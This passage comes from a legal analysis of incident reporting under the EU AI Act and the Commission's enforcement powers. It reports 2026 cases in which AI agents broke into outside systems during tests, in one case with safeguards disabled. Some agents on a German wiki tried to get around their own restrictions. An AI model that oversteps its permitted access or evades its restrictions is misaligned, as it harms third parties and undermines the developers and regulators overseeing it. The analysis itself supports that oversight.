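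### Providers that have not signed the Code

The only reporting deadline for Meta and other providers outside the Code is Article 55's phrase "without undue delay", which allows some delay for a good reason. Time spent stopping an attack or confirming that the company's own model was involved would probably be justified. Waiting for a complete root cause analysis would probably not be, because the article requires only "relevant information". Recital 115, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, applies the phrase to keeping track of the incident as well as to reporting it. A provider that starts its investigation late may therefore be in breach even if it reports the results promptly.

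How many days this allows is debatable. A provider could argue that lawmakers set deadlines in Article 73 and chose not to set any in Article 55, so the Commission cannot impose them through a voluntary code. The Commission could reply that Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems at most 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 in most other cases, and that developers of the most powerful models should not have longer. The Commission has the better argument on these harms, because the Code's deadlines for them are almost the same as those in a binding law. Its case is weaker on cybersecurity breaches, because the five-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73 and it is doubtful that a breach without a listed harm is a serious incident.

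A provider that has not signed the Code would still be sensible to follow its deadlines and to record its reasons if it misses one. It can also use the Commission's template, which Digital Policy Alert describes as a way to show compliance with Article 55 itself.

Signatories cannot rely on the deadlines alone, because Commitment 9 also requires them to report "without undue delay". Each deadline is the latest permissible date. A signatory that has all the facts on the first day but waits until the fifteenth has arguably delayed without reason.

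The Code mentions that smaller companies could be exempt from some reporting commitments, but it does not specify which ones.

### A theft discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory's security team discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the parameters of its best model. The intruder got in on 20 January with an employee's stolen password. The provider does not need to investigate whether its model was involved, because the model is what the intruder took. The five days for reporting therefore start on the day of the discovery.

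| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider discovers the theft |
| 6 March | Last day for the initial report |
| 3 April | Last day for the first update, if the initial report went out on 6 March |
| 30 April | The provider resolves the incident |
| 29 June | Last day for the final report |

Since 6 March is a Saturday, a careful provider would report by Friday 5 March. The updates run from the date of the initial report, so they would also be due earlier, on 2 April and 30 April. If the provider resolved the incident on 30 April, it could argue that it no longer owed the second update, but sending a short one would avoid the question.

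The initial report would give 20 January as the start date and 1 March as the provisional end date. It would identify the stolen version of the model and describe what the provider knew about how the intruder got in. It would list the logs that show the copying and describe the provider's response, such as cancelling the password and isolating the storage. The provider might recommend that the authorities watch for the model on criminal forums.

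Two of the fields do not fit a theft well. The theft may not have harmed anyone outside the company yet, so the provider would name itself as the victim and describe the harm that could follow. The root cause analysis focuses on the model's outputs, but no output led to this theft. The provider should say so and explain how its security failed.

By 30 April, the provider has closed the route the intruder used, changed its access controls and assessed what someone could do with the stolen model. It cannot recover the copy, but the definition of "resolved" requires it to repair the harm only where possible. The provider can therefore stop sending updates while the thief still has the model. If the thief used the model in an attack in September, the provider would probably have to send a new report, and the deadline would depend on the harm.

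Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later. The provider would keep its notes dated 1 March 2027 until at least 1 March 2032, and a final report dated 29 June 2027 until at least 29 June 2032. Cybersecurity and personal data laws may set earlier deadlines for notifying other authorities of the same theft.

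### How reports go wrong

A report can meet the deadline counted from the date the provider says it became aware of the incident and still be late, if the provider actually became aware earlier. In the example, a monitoring tool might have flagged an unusual transfer on 22 January, and an engineer might have closed the alert as a false alarm. The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. The provider would say that it became aware on 1 March, but the AI Office could ask whether the alert had already given the provider reasonable grounds for suspicion.

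The nine items do not include the date the provider became aware of the incident, so an official reviewing the report should ask for it, along with the first alert, the internal messages about that alert and the minutes of the meeting that classified the event. A gap of weeks between the first alert and the claimed date would not prove a breach, but the provider should be able to explain it. Outside information, such as a customer's earlier warning email, can also show that the claimed date is too late.

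It is normal for the root cause to be unknown in an early report, and the Code allows for this. It becomes a problem when the updates stop making progress. A reviewer can check for this by comparing updates to see whether a sentence such as "the investigation is ongoing" returns every four weeks with no new findings, tests or dates. A vague answer can hide the same problem. "The model behaved unexpectedly" describes the incident without explaining it, and a proper analysis would include the inputs, the outputs and the safeguard that should have stopped them. With AI agents, the provider may never find a full explanation despite an honest effort. In that case, a good final report sets out which explanations the provider tested and why it rejected them.

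Lost evidence is harder to put right. If the provider in the example deletes its access logs after 30 days, the logs from 20 January will be gone when it discovers the theft 40 days later. It may never learn how the intruder got in or whether they took anything else. The five-year rule does not prevent this, because it covers only information that signatories gather for Commitment 9, which does not clearly include routine logs not yet linked to an incident. The Code's recital on incident reporting mentions the danger, but no measure in Commitment 9 sets a minimum period for keeping such logs.

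A reviewer could notice missing logs if the chain of events begins abruptly on the date of the oldest surviving log, here 30 January, or if the report names a start date but lists no material from that period. The AI Office could then ask when the provider set its deletion period and whether anyone had suggested a longer one. Signatories have agreed to track their key decisions on managing systemic risk and to show them to the office on request, so they should have an answer. A provider can limit the loss by suspending automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, before deciding whether the event is reportable.

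## How the duty worked in the incidents of 2026

The reporting duty had applied for almost a year before a prominent incident tested it. In July 2026, OpenAI notified the European Commission that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By mid-September, three more episodes had become public: intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations, the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI agents, and the RubyGems incident. They arose largely while the companies were testing their own models, so the dispute over the Act's testing exemption affects them.

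Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the incident reports, so outsiders have to work out the dates from spokespeople, company statements and the press. The Code's deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and that day is public for only one of the four episodes.

### Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk activity to measure the full extent of the models' cyber skills. The Portuguese news article *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, from ECO, puts the number of agents at more than 700.

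Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack itself. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Until then Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was therefore probably the only company that could connect the attack to its models.

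According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the attack, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July. The 20 July date matters most under the Code because a finding of likely involvement is enough to start the reporting period.

On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification about the incident from OpenAI and was in contact with the company, but he gave no details of the exchange. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July. The officials did not say how OpenAI first made contact. It may have called or emailed, then sent the formal notification by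 23 July.

The Code's five-day deadline fits the attack best. Whether OpenAI met it depends on when it became aware.

| If OpenAI became aware on | Last day for the initial report | Was OpenAI on time? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, when the attack ended | 18 July | Only if it reported at least three days before its public announcement |
| 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 21 July | Yes, if the contact before the announcement amounted to a report |
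| 20 July, the date OpenAI gives | 25 July | Yes |

By its own account, OpenAI reported at least two days before the deadline. But an alert that reached an engineer during the attack could arguably count as the company's knowledge, which would start the reporting period a week earlier. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, observed that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. The date of 20 July also came from OpenAI. If the AI Office instead classed the event as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law, OpenAI would have had 15 days and would have met the deadline from any of the three dates.

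If OpenAI sent its initial report between 21 and 23 July and had not yet resolved the incident, its first update was due between 18 and 20 August. It is not public whether the AI Office received one, but OpenAI's public account of the attack changed. In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. On 26 August, it said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an "internal-only research model" had primarily driven the attack.

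This correction weakens the case that OpenAI had to report the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out, whereas the testing exemption is much more likely to cover an internal research model. However, the word "primarily" leaves open that other models played a part. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still called it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, and the notification does not settle the question.

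### Anthropic's three intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

According to the officials' statement of 31 July, Anthropic first contacted the Commission no later than the day of the announcement. The date Anthropic became aware of the intrusions is not public. If it first contacted the Commission on 30 July, it met the five-day deadline as long as it became aware of them on or after 25 July.

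The gap between April and July is not in itself a breach of the Code. A company that takes three months to discover an intrusion by its own model has still failed in some way, but the outside sources Measure 9.1 relies on would have helped little here unless the victims had noticed the intrusions and gone public.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic sent a formal incident report or only briefed the Commission. The officials said that both companies would provide more information and that the Commission might "follow up more formally". On 9 November, journalists asked Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. She said yes, according to ECO, but did not address each incident separately. Anthropic therefore probably filed a formal report on these three intrusions, but this is unconfirmed.

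Both companies notified the Commission before it could penalise them for failing to report, so fear of an immediate fine cannot explain the notifications. However, both knew that the Commission would gain enforcement powers within days and would soon be asking questions anyway. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement alongside the launch of the EU's new enforcement team, whose powers began on 2 August.

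### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for software developers that anyone can edit. It had been dormant, with about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, pass each other links and answers, and leave tips for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or to exploit security flaws in the site.

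Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed this from the wiki's edit history. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Other outlets give totals between 15,000 and 17,000. The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It also disputed some of the researchers' interpretations, as Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* notes.

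Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. On 7 September, Regnier took questions about the wiki at a briefing in Brussels. EFE quotes him as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, was examining it and remained in close contact with the company. He declined to say when the report had arrived. Benin Web TV and Hennis wrote that the report concerned the wiki. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki.

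More outlets support the first version, but they all depend on one answer by one spokesperson. EFE's wording leaves room for doubt, because Regnier had just said that there had been several such cases lately, and the Commission already had OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*, he confirms a report "in this case", which suggests he meant the wiki. But that phrase is not enough to settle the matter, because it is a Ukrainian translation and the article attributes the relevant duties to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, instead of the AI Act.

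Euractiv's version probably comes from the same briefing. Its statement about the wiki refers readers to its earlier article on the Commission's warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", a phrase Hennis attributes to Regnier on the same Monday. Euractiv may have asked a follow-up question, or its journalist may have understood the answer differently. One reason to doubt its version is that a spokesperson who answered a question about the wiki by confirming an older report on another incident would be giving a misleading reply. The question should stay open until a recording of the briefing or a plain statement from either side settles it.

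Whether OpenAI reported the wiki affects what can be inferred about its threshold for reporting. If it did, it reported an event that fits none of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident well. Nobody died, no infrastructure stopped, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is far from serious damage to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had a reason to report it anyway, because it had just admitted that its disclosure practices needed to improve and arguing about a definition would have looked bad. If OpenAI did not report the wiki, it was probably relying on that definition.

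It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported on time. Hennis cites Reuters reporting that the company's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before it said anything publicly. If the attempts to exploit the site's flaws counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline would have passed well before 4 September. A report sent in August could have met it, but one sent only after the news broke would have been late. The answer depends on the date of the report, which Regnier declined to give.

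The agents left traces on a public wiki for two months. Hennis points out that Measure 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which deals with monitoring after release, lists public forums and software repositories among the places a signatory may watch. Watching them is optional, and the measure concerns models already on the market, so OpenAI did not necessarily neglect a commitment by missing the wiki. But OpenAI could have used this method, and it was outsiders who found the traces.

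### RubyGems

RubyGems is the only one of the four episodes for which the Commission has said it received no formal report. The activity by OpenAI's agents dates from May. According to Euractiv, independent security researchers published an account on 11 September claiming that the agents had targeted the software library and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

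A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the term "serious incident" rather narrowly.

A report was not clearly due on either version of the facts. If OpenAI is right, its agents used a public service much as any programmer would. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but an attempt that causes none of the listed harms is a near miss. Evidence that the agents got in and damaged something would change this, but the researchers' claim, as Euractiv relays it, is about what the agents tried to do.

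The RubyGems activity may still have belonged in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, under the Code's item on patterns. The activity at RubyGems and on the wiki came before that attack, and in all three cases OpenAI agents reached outside services in ways the company had not intended. If OpenAI knew about the earlier events when it prepared the report, or learned of them while the Hugging Face incident was still open, it had good reason to mention them. Whether it did is not public.

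### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode on 5 September, it promised to publish rules within weeks for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE. Misaligned behaviour here means actions by a model that its developer did not intend. OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, with further examples of such behaviour. Euractiv describes the rules as an internal arrangement for reporting incidents faster.

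The framework only partly overlaps with Article 55, because it covers events based on a model's behaviour, while the AI Act covers them based on harm. An agent that leaves messages on a stranger's website is misaligned even if it damages nothing, so the event falls under the framework but probably not under the Act. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, that is a serious incident under the Act, but it need not involve misalignment, because the model may have done exactly what its user asked.

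Public disclosure under the framework could still help the AI Office learn of near misses that the law does not require anyone to report. It does not replace a report to the office, and Euractiv's account mentions no commitment to send one. The framework is also a company policy that OpenAI can change at any time, and the Commission can enforce it only where it overlaps with the Act or, less directly, the Code.

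An incident in Australia shows why the speed of reporting was a concern. An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

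The Code's early initial report addresses that mistake. It did not protect Australia, because the AI Office does not relay reports to other governments. But OpenAI had accepted the principle of early reporting in Europe a year earlier and did not apply it elsewhere.

### Other companies and outside testers

Such incidents may be more common than the attention on OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October, and according to Punto Informatico, the incidents under discussion also involved Google DeepMind, Meta and outside evaluators. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) also mentions hacking incidents with Meta's models.

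Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, as Fischer and Presta describe. Whether Google told the AI Office in the meantime does not appear to be public. In an outside test, the laboratory sees the incident first, but Article 55 binds the provider, so the reporting deadline may not start until the laboratory tells the provider. A contract can require the laboratory to do so. Without one, the AI Office depends on the laboratory choosing to tell the provider.

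Meta's position is different because the Code's deadlines do not bind it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta had to report, or whether it reported without undue delay, unless they know what happened and when the company found out.

In another type of incident, people misuse an AI tool and its developer may not know about it. An attack on the Commission itself is an example. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it internally on 26 October. It told the public on 19 November, after Politico had reported the attack, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Regnier said that someone had misused a publicly available AI tool and that the Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution. He did not name the tool, but Politico identified it as ARTEX, a program that uses AI to look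 for weaknesses in computer systems.

The identity of the model that powered the program is not public. If it was a general-purpose model with systemic risk, its provider might have had something to report, but only after learning that its model was involved. A provider can search its logs for traces of an attack if the model runs on its own servers, but not if attackers run released parameters on their own machines. In this case the victim was the institution that receives the reports, and it could have told the provider that its model was involved.

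The attack also shows that late publication does not necessarily mean late reporting. The Commission kept quiet in public for four weeks, but Regnier said it was in close contact with CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, and with the European Data Protection Supervisor. Similarly, a company that hides an incident from the press may have reported it properly to the AI Office, so Google's two months of public silence do not prove that it breached the Act.

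### The questions of 6 November

The AI Office sent general requests for information to more than 30 companies in August. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's intrusions because the office considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen describing the requests, which covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October story may be about those rather than a separate set.

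The questions of Friday 6 November are easier to pin down. Virkkunen described them to four Portuguese journalists three days later in Lisbon, and Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* gives the fullest account. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic:

- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incidents had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
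- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson later added another subject: reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Most of these questions cover information that an initial report under the Code should already contain. With complete reports on every incident, officials could have answered the question about models themselves, and usually the one about Europe too. The AI Office still sent its questions more than three months after the Hugging Face attack. The reports may have been incomplete, or the office may have been looking for unreported incidents. Virkkunen's remarks at least partly support the second explanation. She said the Commission had received reports but lacked the full picture, and sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

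She did not accuse the two companies of hiding anything. She said that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She also said that companies always have to report any incident, but Article 55 requires them to report only serious ones. A company could therefore have left a near miss unreported without breaking the law, and the Commission could have learned of it from a newspaper.

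Uuk reported that no answers had arrived by 24 November, when the Commission was still gathering information about incidents from the companies. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. That seems to overstate how far the Office had gone, at least earlier in the month, because Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible.

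### The dates side by side

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the AI Office heard, and from whom | How the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three intrusions | During tests dating back to April | Not public | By 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July |
| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before OpenAI spoke publicly in September, according to Reuters | Disputed. If OpenAI reported it, by 7 September | Researchers and Reuters, early September |
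| RubyGems | May | Not public | No formal report by 18 September | Researchers, 11 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | By 23 July and probably by 21 July, from OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July. OpenAI named its models on 21 July |

Only the last row can be properly checked against a deadline, and OpenAI met that deadline if its own dates are right. The Commission has not found that any of the companies broke the reporting duty.

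The Commission has clearly confirmed two notifications, both for incidents that the companies announced themselves. In the other two cases, outside researchers told the public first, and a report is either missing or in dispute. One possible explanation is legal, since the models broke into other organisations' systems in the first two incidents and the known facts of the other two are milder. Another is that companies tell the regulator when they expect the news to come out. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the press, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long. Four incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

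The public cases may also make compliance look worse than it is. Companies send their reports in confidence, so the table would omit any incident that a company reported promptly and never publicised. Virkkunen's evidence matters because her officials see the confidential reports, and she still said that some incidents reached Brussels through the press.

The table also suggests that slow discovery is a bigger problem than slow reporting. Anthropic's tests went back to April, and the wiki filled up for seven weeks. A provider could therefore meet every deadline and the AI Office could still hear about an event months later. In October, the scientific panel's experts were concerned that many incidents go unreported while leading laboratories build stronger models with inadequate security, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

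Rules in the United States have similar weaknesses. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three states define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition. A shorter deadline would have made little difference for incidents that companies had not yet noticed or did not consider serious.

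In November, several civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell proposed a different remedy in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as those about computing use and evaluation results. The date on which a company says it became aware of an incident is also a claim of this kind. On present public evidence, the finding that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on time depends on the date OpenAI gave.

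## What the AI Office can do with a report

After reporting an incident, the provider must send updates, but the report does not start any procedure at the AI Office. The office can question the provider, open a wider inquiry, or file the report and do nothing more. If it acts, it uses the Commission's powers in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act to establish whether a company has broken the rules and to make it comply. It does this through letters, deadlines and formal decisions.

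The Commission would normally use its powers in this order:

| Step | Precondition | Time the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Set in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Set in each access decision |
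| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days to comment |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission can use its other powers before it opens formal proceedings for a fine.

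### Requests for information

The Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents, so the office can ask for a provider's incident records as well as the report it received. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

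The AI Office can use Article 91 only to assess compliance, not merely to gather facts for the victim of an attack. This limit is weak in practice, because almost any question about an incident also concerns whether the provider secured its model and reported properly.

A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. In competition cases, EU courts have held that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not admit an infringement. The same probably applies to AI providers.

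The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, but accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, a lawyer well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed the requests, so they cannot have gone out on the 29th. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

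The AI Office sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, Virkkunen says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. One of the safety questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin. The office also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate models.

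On 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' report five days later was therefore probably about the August letters.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but not a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. A provider could say that the title misled it, which might help reduce a fine but is a poor reason not to answer.

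On 9 November, eleven weeks after the letters went out, the office was still analysing the companies' replies, according to ECO, and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents. A request about a single incident could be much faster, because the Act sets no minimum deadline. The office could ask for an answer within a day or two, although a provider could object that such a short deadline is disproportionate.

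### Alerts, complaints and tips

The office can also learn of a problem from its scientific panel. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers, but it does not have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline. The provider's rights begin only when the Commission acts on the alert.

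Providers report to the office, not the panel, so the experts depend on the office or public news to learn of an incident. They have signed confidentiality declarations, which should make it easier to share reports with them. If they lack information, they can ask the Commission to request it from a provider.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, in which a model acts outside its developer's control. The European Commission describes the meeting as a discussion, which is different from an alert. Punto Informatico writes that the office followed the panel's advice in requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but if it means the August letters, those went out more than six weeks before the meeting.

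A company that builds on another firm's model can complain about the model's provider under Article 89(2). It must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the complaint and sign a form. According to PPC Land, it cannot remain anonymous, because the Commission checks whether it is entitled to complain. The office does not have to investigate a complaint. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the complainant give its views.

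The whistleblower tool, which takes anonymous tips from insiders, is more useful for incidents during testing, because an employee who saw an agent escape will know about it long before any customer does. Officials can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who the employee is. The provider may not find out about a tip until the office requests information from it, and the office can then compare the provider's answers with the employee's account.

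### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if a provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. The second ground is more useful after an incident because the office does not have to finish a round of questions first.

The procedural regulation gives the Commission broad access. It can ask for:

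- the model's parameters and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials interact with the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

A decision requiring access must specify the kind of access and the deadline, and can set minimum speeds so that the provider cannot slow the tests. The provider must grant access without technical obstacles that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the testers did.

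The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, but it normally selects other experts through a call for applications, a list based on such a call, or a procurement procedure. It has to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Because the big laboratories hire many of the specialists who test frontier models, this could rule out some of the best candidates. The provider can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the regulation does not suspend the evaluation during an objection.

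No rule sets a time limit for evaluations. An evaluation might take weeks if panel members do the testing and the provider cooperates. Recruiting outside experts could add months.

The best evidence on timing is the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The EU sought access to it for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic let ENISA analyse the model. Swissinfo reported that on 23 July the Commission was still negotiating its own tests and wanted terms that would not put essential EU infrastructure at risk or let Anthropic obtain sensitive information.

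At the time, the Commission could not insist on access. It could now set the terms itself and fine a provider for refusing. The rule on logging, part of a regulation the Commission adopted only three days before Swissinfo's report, also addresses its worry about sensitive information. But some of the delay came from the Commission's own questions about how to test a hacking model safely, and legal powers don't answer those. For that, the Commission needs a secure place to run the model and people who know how to use it, ideally before an incident makes the test urgent.

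ENISA's earlier access did not fill this gap. The agency can study a model and advise the Commission, but the AI Act gives it no power to order an AI provider to make changes.

An evaluation shows what a model can do, but not necessarily what it did during an incident. To reconstruct the incident, officials need the logs, messages and settings from that day. They would ask for most of these under Article 91, if the provider has kept them.

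### Requiring measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

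The reference to Articles 53 and 54 leaves out Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can use it to make a provider fix a poor reporting procedure. The Commission can demand the missing information under Article 91 and fine the provider for the breach, but these measures put only indirect pressure on the provider to fix the procedure.

Ordering better safeguards expressly requires an evaluation first, but restricting or withdrawing a model does not, even though it is the most drastic measure. The Commission would still have to show that a restriction or withdrawal was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult without evidence from the model. It would probably evaluate first unless the danger was obvious.

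The office may again hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the case. This seems the most likely outcome after an escape from a test environment, because the provider will usually want to repair the environment anyway. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

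Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state its reasons, tell the provider how to appeal and normally allow it at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases, the Commission can decide first and hear the provider afterwards.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more such corrective orders than major penalties in the first year, Help Net Security reports. He thinks an order to stop using a system threatens a business more than a large fine does. This is a technology supplier's prediction, but it fits how regulators tend to begin enforcing new rules.

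### Interim measures

The procedural regulation does allow interim measures. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order them by decision before it opens proceedings for a fine, and they can include keeping a model off the market. It must show two things:

- The case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
- There is a *prima facie* infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

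The infringement condition matters most after an incident, because the provider may have broken no rule. A model can be stolen despite good security, for example, and the provider can report the theft the next day. The Commission would still have to find an infringement, such as poor cybersecurity or an inadequate risk assessment, before it could impose interim measures, however dangerous the situation was.

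The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge. The AI Act empowers the Commission to adopt detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, but does not mention interim measures against model providers. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, explicitly provides for them. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power through an implementing regulation. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only clarifies how to do so in urgent cases. That answer is reasonable for keeping a model off the market but weaker for measures that Article 93 does not mention.

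It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring an interim order. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure under Article 93, but the power to issue interim orders is in another regulation. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the decision and no limit on how long the measure lasts. Even interim measures can take months to order. In 2019, the Commission ordered them against the chipmaker Broadcom almost four months after opening its competition case. It could act faster against an AI provider because it can postpone the hearing in an urgent case, but it would still have to draft a decision that could withstand a court challenge.

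### Fines

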